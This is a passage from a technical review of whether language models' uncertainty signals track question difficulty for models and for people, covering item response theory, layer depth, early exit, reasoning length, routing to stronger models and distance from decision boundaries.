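Here b is the difficulty, a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance that a solver with almost no ability guesses right. If c is 0.2, as with a blind guess among five options, a solver whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 60% of the time. The extra parameters change students' rankings only a little. According to *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023), ENEM's IRT scores have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of questions a student gets right. IRT normally uses only right-or-wrong marks, but *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language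 Models* (2026) also fits it to models' answer probabilities.

When every solver answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as their failure rates, so studies that use rank correlations get the same result with either measure. The Rasch model assumes that if one question is harder than another for one solver, it is harder for every solver, so a single difficulty scale doesn't fit both people and language models if they find different questions hard.

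### Eight language models on competition mathematics

Bao and colleagues measured how hard a problem was by how often models other than the one under study failed it. They tested eight open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC.

One of their uncertainty measures is how often a model changes its answer when only the wording or layout of a problem changes. The table shows Qwen3-8B's answers to seven versions of the earlier complex-number problem. The correct answer is E.

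| Change to the problem | Answer |
|---|---|
| Different wording | E |
| Equation placed before the question | A |
| Equivalent notation | E |
| Outline with headings | A |
| Dialogue between two people | None usable |
| Answer options in a table | A |
| Translation into Chinese | None usable |

Four of the 21 pairs of answers match, so the uncertainty score is the remaining 17/21, or 0.81. An unusable answer never counts as a match, even with another unusable answer. Without the two unusable answers, 4 of 10 pairs would match and the score would be 0.60, so part of this model's apparent uncertainty comes from failing to give a readable answer.

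The next table gives rank correlations with difficulty, averaged over models. "Solved" means the model under study answered the original version correctly. Bao and colleagues computed semantic entropy from seven sampled answers to the original version, and averaged token entropy over the whole solution.

| Measure | HARP, all | HARP, solved | E2H-AMC, all | E2H-AMC, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
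| Changed answers under rewording | 0.532 | 0.423 | 0.557 | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.398 | 0.508 | 0.476 |
| Length of the solution | 0.573 | 0.481 | 0.489 | 0.588 |
| Token entropy | 0.236 | 0.150 | 0.262 | 0.133 |

A single model's changes of answer therefore help predict which problems other models fail, though a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the difficulty ranking. Token entropy is much less informative, probably because it also rises when the model chooses between equivalent phrasings.

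The averages cover different models because Bao and colleagues measured rewording and semantic entropy on four models per collection and the other two signals on all eight. Token entropy still had the lowest correlation in each of the eight runs with all four measures.

Asking the models directly gave results in between. Before solving a problem, they estimated their chance of getting it right, and the resulting uncertainty correlated with difficulty at 0.386 on HARP and 0.293 on E2H-AMC. Their ratings of the problem's difficulty on a five-point scale correlated more strongly, at 0.466 and 0.390. Solution length predicted difficulty about as well as the best uncertainty measures, although it isn't a measure of uncertainty.

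The rewording measure also worked outside mathematics. Its correlations with difficulty ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 for three models on reading comprehension, logic and MMLU questions, while token entropy's correlations with difficulty were sometimes negative.

### Correctly and incorrectly answered problems

Bao and colleagues take the correlations among solved problems as evidence that the signals contain information about difficulty beyond the model's own correctness. This is true if correctness means the result of one attempt, but a model that answers correctly once might not do so every time. Qwen3-8B solved the complex-number problem in its original wording but in only two of the seven other wordings, so its chance of solving that problem was well below 1. The signals may still be measuring the model's own chance of error, which tends to be higher on problems that other models fail. A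 stricter test would compare problems that the model solves equally often over many attempts.

The correlations were much weaker among problems the model answered incorrectly. Over both collections, they were 0.18 for rewording, 0.14 for semantic entropy, 0.21 for length and 0.16 for token entropy. These problems are mostly hard, so there is less variation in difficulty to detect. Even so, when a model is wrong, its uncertainty is a weak predictor of whether other models would also fail, which limits its use for routing questions to a stronger model.

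Uncertainty can also match a problem's difficulty better than it matches the model's own error. One HARP problem gives √(x + 2) = 2 and asks for (x + 2)². Qwen3-8B got the original version wrong but answered all seven rewordings correctly, so its uncertainty score was zero. The other seven models solved the problem. The score therefore matched the problem's low difficulty, but a user relying on it would have had no warning of the wrong answer.

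### Difficulty for models and difficulty for people

Problems that are hard for these models are only sometimes hard for people. As mentioned earlier, the correlations with human-derived difficulty were 0.354 on HARP (95% interval 0.282 to 0.430) and 0.535 on E2H-AMC (0.467 to 0.598).

Noise in the models' failure rates can't explain all of this mismatch. Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and correlated the two groups' difficulty rankings. On E2H-AMC the median correlation was 0.82, so the models' rankings were much closer to each other than to the human labels. On HARP the median was 0.46, so the ranking depends heavily on which models are in the group.

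A signal that predicts difficulty for models may therefore be a poor guide to difficulty for people. If the rewording measure were related to human difficulty only through model difficulty, we would expect its correlation with human difficulty to be about 0.53 × 0.35 = 0.19 on HARP and 0.56 × 0.54 = 0.30 on E2H-AMC. The real correlations could be higher or lower, and finding them requires comparing the measure directly with human results.

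The mismatch also appears outside competition mathematics. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated 21 language models as students and fitted the Rasch model to their answers to estimate each question's difficulty. The rank correlation between these estimates and difficulty for real examinees was 0.39 on the mathematics part of the SAT, about 0.3 on two tests of reading and writing, and 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam (USMLE).

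The USMLE result is so low partly because the exam was too easy for the models. For 75.6% of the questions, about 90% or more of the models answered correctly. Even among the third of questions that were hardest for medical students, 70.4% were easy for nearly all the models. When almost every model solves two questions, we can't tell from their answers which one is harder.

### Student exam results

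*Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2024) compared models' uncertainty with students' answers to 451 unpublished questions from a biopsychology course at the University of Groningen. Each question had three options, and on average 70.3% of students chose the right one. Four open models answered each question six times, once for each order of the options. Zotos and colleagues averaged each option's probability over the six orders and compared the entropy of these averages with the entropy of the students' choices.

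The correlations were weak to moderate. They were lower for both the least accurate model, Mistral 7B (73.8% correct), and the most accurate, Llama 3 70B (89.8%), than for the two in between. Among question types, they were often strongest for questions with two gaps to fill, such as "Homeostasis is to ___ as allostasis is to ___", and weakest for sentence-completion questions. But only 20 questions had two gaps, so this difference could be due to chance.

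The entropy of students' choices can be low even when a question is very hard, for example if 90% of students choose the same wrong option. Zotos and colleagues also compared the probability a model gave the right answer with the share of students who chose it, which avoids this problem. These correlations were also weak, at 0.23 for Mistral 7B.

In a follow-up, *Are You Doubtful?* (2024), Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim trained a predictor of the share of students who get a question right, using uncertainty scores from nine open models, features of the question's text, or both. They tested it on a larger set of biopsychology questions, the USMLE, and Cambridge tests of English reading. The table shows how much each version reduced squared error compared with always predicting the average, using the better text method in each case.

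| Information used | Biopsychology | USMLE | Cambridge reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 21% | 3% | −1% |
| Uncertainty only | 23% | 5% | 8% |
| Both | 34% | 15% | 19% |

On every exam, uncertainty and text together predict difficulty better than text alone, but most of the variation in difficulty remains unexplained. The gain from uncertainty alone is smallest on the USMLE, which Li and colleagues found too easy for most models.

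This study also uses "uncertainty" in an unusual sense. Its scores are the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer and the share of option orders in which the model chooses that answer. Both scores require the answer key, and a model that is confidently wrong is scored as highly uncertain. The study is therefore evidence that models and students tend to fail the same questions, and weaker evidence that models are unsure about the questions students fail. The method is still useful for predicting difficulty, because a teacher writing an exam has the answer key.

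The strongest result with student data comes from *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (Zotos, de Jong and colleagues, 2025). They applied the same approach to true-or-false questions from two university courses, on neural networks and on advanced machine learning. Rankings from the best predictor based on uncertainty scores alone had correlations of 0.81 and 0.58 with students' results. Three professors who knew the subject but had not taught the courses reached at most 0.24. Google's Gemini 2.5, which directly estimated the share of students who would answer correctly, reached 0.28 and 0.35.

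These figures are very imprecise because the predictor was tested on only about 12 questions for neural networks and about 11 for machine learning. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.44 to 0.95 for neural networks and −0.03 to 0.88 for machine learning. Also, 0.81 and 0.58 are the best results from three types of predictor. Another type, trained on the same uncertainty scores, reached only 0.27 and 0.28. The professors and Gemini rated nearly all the questions, so their results are not directly comparable with the predictor's.

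### HotpotQA and Brazilian entrance exams

The questions in HotpotQA often require facts from several sources, and each is labeled easy, medium or hard. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave these questions to a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and access to web search. They sampled 20 answers per question and grouped them by meaning, as is done when computing semantic entropy. The number of different meanings per question overlapped substantially across the three labels.

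This suggests that the labels are a poor guide to the model's uncertainty, but overlap alone doesn't rule out a moderate correlation, and Shi and colleagues report no correlation coefficient. The labels may also not fit the task, because HotpotQA normally comes with supporting passages, while in this test the model had to find its own evidence on the web. That could make an "easy" question hard or a "hard" one easy.

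Results from Brazil look more favourable. In *Alvorada-Bench*, Godoy (2025) gave 20 models 4,515 questions from five university entrance exams, including ENEM. With each answer, the models rated their confidence and the question's difficulty from 0 to 10. Answers with the highest confidence were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell. Models were also less confident on questions they rated as harder.

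The link between confidence and accuracy is good evidence that a model's stated confidence can identify its likely errors on these exams. The link between confidence and the model's own difficulty ratings is much weaker evidence, because the model gives both numbers in the same response. It shows that the two numbers are consistent with each other, but not that students find the same questions hard.

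Brant and colleagues had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM questions and compared the ratings with official IRT difficulties, which are based on students' answers. With each model's best prompt, rank correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. OpenAI's o3 rated the questions about two to three points too easy on a ten-point scale. The models saw English translations with pictures replaced by written descriptions, which may have lowered the correlations. The study did not measure the models' uncertainty about their own answers, so it doesn't contradict Godoy's finding that confidence tracks accuracy.

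### Why the results differ

How well uncertainty tracks difficulty depends on the signal used, even when the models and problems are the same, as the gap between rewording and token entropy shows. It also depends on whose failures are used to measure difficulty. Language models learn from similar text, so one model's uncertainty is likely to match other models' failures better than students' failures. A student may fail a biopsychology question because they skipped a chapter, but a model that has learned the textbook would not fail for that reason.

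The range of difficulty also affects the correlations. In the larger biopsychology set, at least 60% of students answered 81% of the questions correctly, so most questions were fairly easy. Suppose uncertainty has a linear correlation of 0.55 with difficulty over a wide range of questions. In a set with half the standard deviation of difficulty, the correlation would drop to about 0.31, even if uncertainty changed with difficulty in the same way. Mixing exams of different levels has the opposite effect. Godoy's models averaged 86.2% on ENEM but only 61.4% on the entrance exam of a military engineering institute, so if the two exams were combined, a signal that only distinguished one from the other would appear to track difficulty.

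The Rasch model shows why a very strong model's confidence is a poor measure of how hard questions are for people. If two items differ in difficulty by one unit, a solver whose ability is midway between them has a 62% chance of success on the easier item and a 38% chance on the harder one. If the solver's ability rises by four units, the chances become 98.9% and 97.1%. A perfectly calibrated model of that ability would have almost the same confidence on both items, and the hard-easy effect would reduce the difference further.

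Llama 3 70B was already close to this limit on the biopsychology questions. It chose the same option in all six orders on 90% of them, so those questions couldn't be ranked by how often its answer changed. In *Are You Doubtful?*, Zotos and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs models that can answer the questions without being fully confident about all of them. Today's frontier models are much stronger than the ones in these studies, so researchers who want to estimate difficulty for students may have to keep using older or smaller models. Telling a strong model to act like a weak student is not a substitute, since accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point when Li and colleagues tried it.

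## Whether uncertain inputs need more computation

Models tend to be less certain about questions that other models fail, which is one reason to give uncertain inputs more computation. The extra computation helps only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. A model that gives a fair coin toss 50/50 odds will be just as uncertain after a thousand steps of reasoning, and a model that has never seen the name of the village baker can't work it out by reasoning longer.

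A standard network runs every input through all of its layers, so a single prediction takes the same amount of computation whether the model is certain or not. Within one pass, the claim that uncertain inputs need more computation can only mean that their answers form in later layers. The amount of computation does vary when a language model writes more reasoning before it answers, or when a system passes the question to a larger model.

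### Prediction depth in image classifiers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured where in an image classifier the answer settles. They called their measure prediction depth, and it works as follows:

1. Train the classifier, run its training images through it, and store the activations after a series of layers. Include the raw pixels as layer 0.
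2. Run another image through the classifier. At each layer, find the 30 training images with the most similar activations, and take their most common label as that layer's guess.
3. Find the earliest layer from which every guess matches the network's final prediction. This is the prediction depth.

Suppose the final prediction is "deer" and the guesses from layer 0 to layer 4 are horse, deer, horse, deer, deer. The prediction depth is 3, because the last "horse" guess is at layer 2.

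Baldock and colleagues tested three kinds of network on four sets of small images. Predictions that settled in early layers were more likely to be right and to match the predictions of other networks trained on different random parts of the data. In one network tested on CIFAR-10, the depth at which a prediction settled had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between the two largest logits, so confident predictions tended to settle earlier. The correlation leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

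Prediction depth depends on training as well as on the image. When Baldock and colleagues used a loss that doesn't reward large gaps between logits, the gaps shrank by about five orders of magnitude, and images clustered by class only in the last layers. They also changed the optimiser, so the loss may not be the only cause.

An image can also have two different depths, depending on whether the network trained on it. Baldock and colleagues used these two depths to define four extreme forms of difficulty.

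| Depth when new | Depth when in the training set | Form of difficulty | Typical birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue sky |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare types |

The networks settled on "aeroplane" in early layers for pictures of birds in the sky, and different networks agreed on it. Neither the depth at which a network settles nor disagreement between networks would therefore identify these pictures as hard, although the prediction is nearly always wrong.

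Later layers made the network less accurate on the ostriches. Among the 100 images that best fitted this description, the guesses at layer 4 were right on 98%, while the full network was right on 25%. This result follows largely from how Baldock and colleagues chose the images. They looked for a low depth in training, which means that early layers already group the image with its true class, and a high depth on new data, which means that early guesses differ from the final prediction. The early guess is then likely to be right and the final one wrong. Finding such images also requires their labels, so the result doesn't provide a way to correct new predictions. But it does show that extra layers don't always improve an answer that settles late.

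### Depth in language models

Researchers can read a language model's early guesses with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations after an earlier layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used a version with a small trained correction for each layer. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most common tokens over 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses.

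Predictions of function words and punctuation settled in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. In factual answers with several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token settled later than the rest. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions need fewer layers. These results also fit the idea that uncertain tokens settle later, since little doubt remains about "City" after "New York". But early guesses are mostly common words, and some happen to be right, which makes function words more likely to settle early.

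A token can be hard to predict without being part of a hard problem, so other studies varied the difficulty of whole problems. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed later computation. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by the size of each layer's effect. If layers 10 and 30 had equal effects and no other layer had any, the score would be 20. The score did not rise when competition mathematics problems were harder or when questions required the model to combine more facts.

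In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached the same conclusion for Qwen 2.5 models. They recorded the layer at which the divergence from the final output fell below half its maximum. In a 64-layer model, this was layer 60 for questions about everyday situations, layer 57 for school mathematics and layer 59 for a difficult mathematics competition. Models trained to reason at length did not use more of their layers per token, which suggests that they improve by writing more tokens. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

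Both studies averaged over many tokens, and even the solution to a hard problem contains many easy tokens. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions with one-token answers. Each question is a short story about a family. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The paper measures difficulty by the number of relations in the chain, from 2 to 10.

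In four of the larger models, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The pattern was clearer in models that Curth and colleagues trained on the task without trying to preserve their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps of a calculation. Networks can therefore learn to use more layers on harder inputs, but general-purpose language models seem to do so only to a limited extent.

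These three studies varied difficulty and did not test whether uncertain inputs use more layers. Curth and colleagues measured entropy at each layer, averaged over all the stories. It fell as the answer formed, then rose again in the last layers of almost every model. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the top guess was right on up to 50% of the longest stories at an intermediate layer, but on only 10% at the output, where the top guess was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that this model needed a different prompt format. Uncertainty at the output can therefore arise even when the right answer was the top guess at an earlier layer.

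Late settling can accompany right answers. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of reasoning models on difficult mathematics and science questions. They counted a token as late-settling if the model's prediction came close to its final one only in about the last 15% of layers. The share of these tokens in a response had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with 0.57 for low token entropy and −0.59 for response length.

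This reverses the relation that Baldock and colleagues found in image classifiers, probably because text mixes different kinds of tokens. In Chen and colleagues' example, words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while the results of calculations settle late. A response with many late-settling tokens may therefore contain more calculation and less filler. The correlations also look stronger than they are, because Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the scatter.

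Chen and colleagues also used the measure to choose among 48 responses to the same question. For one model, a majority vote among the half of the responses with the most late-settling tokens was right on 94.7% of questions from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. A vote among all 48 was right on 92.7% and took about twice as much computation. The competition has only 30 questions, so the difference in accuracy is less than one question, and the reduced computation is the clearer benefit.

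### Early exit

Early exit uses uncertainty to decide how many layers to run. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes a common version for classification. After each layer, the system computes a probability for every label and stops once the highest exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9.

The method saves computation without losing accuracy if later layers would not change a confident guess, even when that guess is wrong. A classifier could stop early on an image of a bird against a blue sky and classify it as an aeroplane, and it would lose no accuracy because the full network makes the same mistake. With the ostrich, low confidence at an early layer would keep the computation going, and the extra layers would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

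Early exit saves less computation in newer models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute this to better training and designs that leave less redundancy between layers. Models with more than 20 billion parameters tended to have more potential for early exit than smaller models, and base models tended to have more than specially tuned ones. The number of layers an input seems to need therefore depends on the network as well as the input.

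### Difficulty probes

A network's activations may indicate how hard a problem is even if the number of layers it uses does not. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) measured how many dimensions a model's activations occupy while it works through a problem. This number separated the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark from the hardest with an AUROC of 0.90 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.96 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The separation was almost as good after the first fifth of the solution.

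The larger model succeeded in 48% of its attempts at the hard problems, so the measure did more than detect failure. But distinguishing the easiest level from the hardest is much simpler than ranking all the problems. The result also doesn't show that more reasoning would have helped the model with the hard problems it failed.

*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on human ratings of mathematics problems and then applied it to individual tokens. The probe's difficulty scores differed substantially from the tokens' entropy. If both measures are sound, selecting high-entropy tokens will not give the same set as selecting tokens with high difficulty scores.

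### Reasoning length and difficulty

Reasoning models vary how much they write before answering, and on average they write more for harder problems. *MME-Reasoning* (2025) found this on logic problems with images, and the increase was larger for reasoning models than for chat models. In *ProBench* (2025), a test of competitive programming, most models wrote about 30% more for medium problems than for easy ones, but only 15% more for hard problems than for medium ones. *ProBench* interprets the smaller increase as a sign that models reason too little on hard problems. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that more reasoning would have solved those problems.

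The pattern also depends on whether researchers measure difficulty for models or for people. In *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025), models answered questions about audio recordings. Their reasoning got steadily longer as the questions got harder for models, but it was shortest on questions of medium difficulty for people and longer on those people found easy or hard. In *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching maps to street photographs, Gemini 3 Pro wrote more about the items that took people longer. After training on the task, small Qwen models wrote almost the same amount for every item, even though the training had made them more accurate.

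Long reasoning often accompanies wrong answers. On the four benchmarks in *U-Space*, the median reasoning for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as for right ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used output length to predict errors on a mathematics benchmark and obtained AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. Length predicted errors as well for models without reasoning training as for those with it. But the AUROC of a predictor based on length fell by 0.079 to 0.220 on a different benchmark, so a length that predicts an error on one kind of question may be normal on another.

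The relationship between reasoning length and score can also change direction with the task. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 when its reasoning was in the shortest quarter and 0.58 when it was in the longest. Across models, though, the correlations between length and score were below 0.2, and most were not statistically significant.

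Other signs of uncertainty in the reasoning predict errors. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that the rise and fall of entropy during a solution strongly predicts whether the final answer is right. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found more hedging words per thousand characters in wrong solutions to one set of puzzles, after adjusting for length and for the puzzle. In a second task, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether there was a difference. These signals can show when to doubt an answer, but not whether further reasoning would correct it.

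### When more reasoning changes the answer

Hard questions could cause both long reasoning and errors, so these correlations don't show that longer reasoning causes errors. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing several responses to the same question. Shorter responses were more often right on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. This doesn't prove that stopping earlier would help, since the model may have made a mistake early on and then produced a longer response while trying to correct it.

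A better test assigns the amount of reasoning instead of letting the model choose it. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) did this with questions that can't be settled from the information given, where the right answer is to say so. Models gave that answer 77.1% of the time when they answered directly. When they were told to reason at four increasing lengths, the figure fell to 66.5%, 64.7%, 64.4% and 62.1%. On control questions with a definite answer, accuracy was 83.7% for direct answers and changed by less than two percentage points on average with reasoning.

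More reasoning therefore did the most harm on questions with an uncertain answer, where it may have produced arguments that led models to pick one of the options. This shows that room for doubt in a question is a poor reason to have a model reason for longer. But the experiment classified questions by their content, not by how unsure each model was, so it doesn't show whether a model's own uncertainty predicts the harm.

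Uncertainty measures can also change with the length of the reasoning alone. *U-Space* reports an experiment that lengthened the reasoning without adding useful information, while keeping the question and answer fixed. The measures showed two forms of length sensitivity, in opposite directions, because they combine tokens by different rules. A change in measured uncertainty after longer reasoning therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned anything from that reasoning.

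The benefit of more computation is how much it raises the model's chance of answering correctly. Uncertainty can at best indicate that chance without the extra computation. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. Longer reasoning raises the chance to 95% on the first question, because the model had been skipping a step, but leaves it at 50% on the second, because the model doesn't know a fact. Perfectly calibrated confidence before the longer reasoning is 0.5 for both questions, although only the first is worth the extra time.

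### Tests of routing and adaptive reasoning

Bao and colleagues tested whether uncertainty signals help decide when to use a stronger model. They first grouped questions by difficulty and compared GPT-5.4's accuracy with the average accuracy of two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4-14B.

| Difficulty | Mathematics, small models | Mathematics, GPT-5.4 | MMLU, small models | MMLU, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
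| Hardest | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Hard | 22.9% | 68.6% | 10.0% | 86.7% |
| Easy | 60.8% | 91.9% | 52.0% | 91.8% |
| Easiest | 100% | 93.7% | 100% | 98.3% |

The stronger model helped most in the second-hardest group, by 45.7 percentage points in mathematics and 76.7 on MMLU. It could not help in the easiest group, where the small models were always right. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% suggest that the small models' results helped define the groups, in which case part of this pattern follows from how the groups were defined. The groups are also small, with only 15 questions in each of the two hardest MMLU groups.

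Bao and colleagues argue from the table that questions of moderate uncertainty should go to the stronger model and the most uncertain ones should stay with the weaker model. The figures support this only partly, because the gain was still larger on the hardest questions than on the easy ones in both subjects.

They then tested such a rule with GPT-5.5 as the stronger model. The rule sends a question to GPT-5.5 when the consistency of the small model's answers lies between two thresholds, which they chose using 30 questions from each of four datasets. They tested it on another 70 questions from each dataset (280 in total) and allowed it to send about 10% or 20% of them to GPT-5.5. They compared it with rules based on a single consistency threshold, solution length or token entropy, and with random choice.

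| Small model and budget | Accuracy with two thresholds | Best alternative | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 10% | 81.1% | Random choice, 80.8% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B, 20% | 82.1% | Random choice, 81.9% | 0.29 |
| Phi-4-14B, 10% | 71.1% | Solution length, 70.4% | 0.71 |
| Phi-4-14B, 20% | 76.4% | Random choice, 72.1% | 4.36 |

With 280 questions, a gain of 0.3 points is less than one extra right answer. Only the last row shows a sizeable benefit, about 12 extra right answers, and there the rule sent just 38 questions to GPT-5.5. In three of the four cases, the best alternative was choosing questions at random, so the simpler uncertainty rules did not beat chance. Random choice is a strong baseline because GPT-5.5 is much more accurate than the small models and improves the results on almost any mixture of questions.

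In a further test, most calls to the stronger model did not change whether the answer was right. The rule passed on 92 of the 280 questions for each small model. For Qwen3-8B, the stronger model corrected 11 wrong answers, and the overall accuracy implies that it replaced 2 right answers with wrong ones. The other 79 calls made no difference to correctness. For Phi-4-14B, 25 calls corrected the answer, 1 made it worse and 66 made no difference. The rule also needs extra computation on every question, including those the small model keeps, because measuring consistency takes several answers from that model.

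In their other application, Bao and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied how it reasoned. The model first solved the problem step by step. A policy then used token entropy, the gap between the top two tokens, and solution length to decide whether to keep the solution, revise it, or start again by breaking the problem into smaller ones. They compared this policy with using the same method on all 1,200 test questions.

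| Method | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B tokens | Phi-4-14B accuracy | Phi-4-14B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive policy | 85.6% | 6,121 | 72.8% | 1,359 |
| Step by step | 85.8% | 4,143 | 72.9% | 755 |
| Always revise | 86.7% | 8,922 | 72.5% | 2,159 |
| Always break into parts | 84.9% | 5,847 | 73.4% | 1,630 |

The adaptive policy was slightly less accurate than plain step-by-step reasoning and used 48% more tokens with Qwen3-8B and 80% more with Phi-4-14B. The fixed methods differed by less than two points, so switching between them brought little benefit on average. The result counts against this policy, but a signal that predicted which questions each method would fix might still do better.

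### Choosing inputs for interpretability research

If uncertainty doesn't show that an input needs more computation, it is risky to use it to choose inputs for studying computation. A set of high-entropy inputs will mix questions with several valid answers, questions about facts the model hasn't learned, and questions that require several steps. A researcher who averages over the set may attribute a pattern to "hard reasoning" when most of the inputs don't require it.

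The same problem arises with individual tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found that many high-entropy tokens are words such as "Maybe", "Wait" and "First", probably because the text could continue equally well in several ways. Others belong to formulas, where the choice of token may matter much more. The two groups differ in how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text, which would not be visible from output entropy alone.

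Researchers could separate the causes with a few additional tests on each input:

1. Sample several answers and accept every valid one as right. If the model spreads its probability over right answers, as it does for a city in France, the input is open-ended.
2. Rewrite the question to specify one reading. If the answers now converge on the right one for that reading, the original was unclear.
3. Ask separately for each fact that the answer requires. If the model doesn't know one of them, the input is unfamiliar, at least in part. Supply that fact and test the question again.
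4. If the model knows every fact but still can't combine them reliably, assign short and long reasoning at random. A higher accuracy with long reasoning is evidence that the question needs several steps.
5. Add irrelevant text of the same length as a control, and repeat the tests on inputs with low entropy.

Here is what we would expect for three questions on which a model starts with the same entropy.

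| Question | Specify the reading | Supply a text with the relevant facts | Allow longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? | Answers converge | Both answers remain possible | Both answers remain possible |
| Who is the village baker? | Little change | Answers converge | Little change |
| How many binary digits does the base-16 number 66666 have? | Little change | Little change | Answers converge |

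Real inputs won't always separate so neatly, because longer reasoning can also help a model recall a fact or notice a second interpretation. Step 4 is therefore informative only after the earlier steps. Low-entropy inputs matter too, because a set chosen for uncertainty would leave out the birds that classifiers confidently mistake for aeroplanes.

With the inputs sorted this way, a researcher could hold entropy constant and compare the layers at which the network's answers settle. If answers settled late for all three questions, uncertainty itself might be the cause. If they settled late only for the binary digits, the later layers would more likely be combining intermediate results.

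## Confident errors and distance from the decision boundary

Researchers often think of inputs near the decision boundary as hard and inputs far from it as easy. In a linear classifier with two classes, confidence always rises with distance from the boundary. The classifier computes a score gap d = w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and the boundary is where d = 0. The distance from x to the boundary is |d|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every input, a larger distance means a larger |d| and therefore a higher confidence, 1/(1 + e^(−|d|)). *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) starts from this linear case and uses distance as the confidence score.

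A deep network's boundary is curved, and the exact distance to it is usually infeasible to compute. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) therefore treats the network as linear around each input, so that

distance ≈ score gap / length of the gap's gradient.

The gradient measures how fast the gap changes as the input moves, and it can differ between two inputs with the same gap.

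| Input | Score gap | Confidence | Gradient length | Approximate distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 98% | 2 | 4/2 = 2 |
| B | 4 | 98% | 40 | 4/40 = 0.1 |

The network is equally confident about A and B, but a change one twentieth the size of the one needed to flip its answer on A would flip its answer on B. For the same reason, *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) warns that training a network to have larger score gaps doesn't necessarily move inputs away from the decision boundary.

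*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) assumes that distance from the boundary is proportional to the largest logit, and argues that probabilities lose information about difficulty because they level off far from the boundary. They do level off, with logit gaps of 10 and 20 giving confidences of 99.995% and 99.9999998%. But distance is not proportional to the largest logit for A and B. Adding the same positive number to every logit would also raise the largest one without moving the boundary.

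*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) examined classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs. In all but two of them, the gap between the two highest class scores correlated well with an input's distance to the decision boundary. For those two, a small extra network trained on examples with estimated distances ranked inputs by distance better than the score gap did.

### Adversarial examples and inputs far from the training data

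An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network misclassify it, often with high confidence. People usually can't see the change. Such examples show that a network can confidently classify an input that lies very close to the boundary, as B does. The original picture may still be easy, since people label both versions correctly and the network may label the original correctly too.

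The change also has to point in the right direction. Suppose B is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which the network receives as 3,072 numbers. Moving it 0.1 units against the gradient closes the gap of 4. Moving it 0.1 units in a random direction typically changes the gap by only about 4/√3,072, or 0.07. An input can be very close to the boundary and still keep its label when random noise is added.

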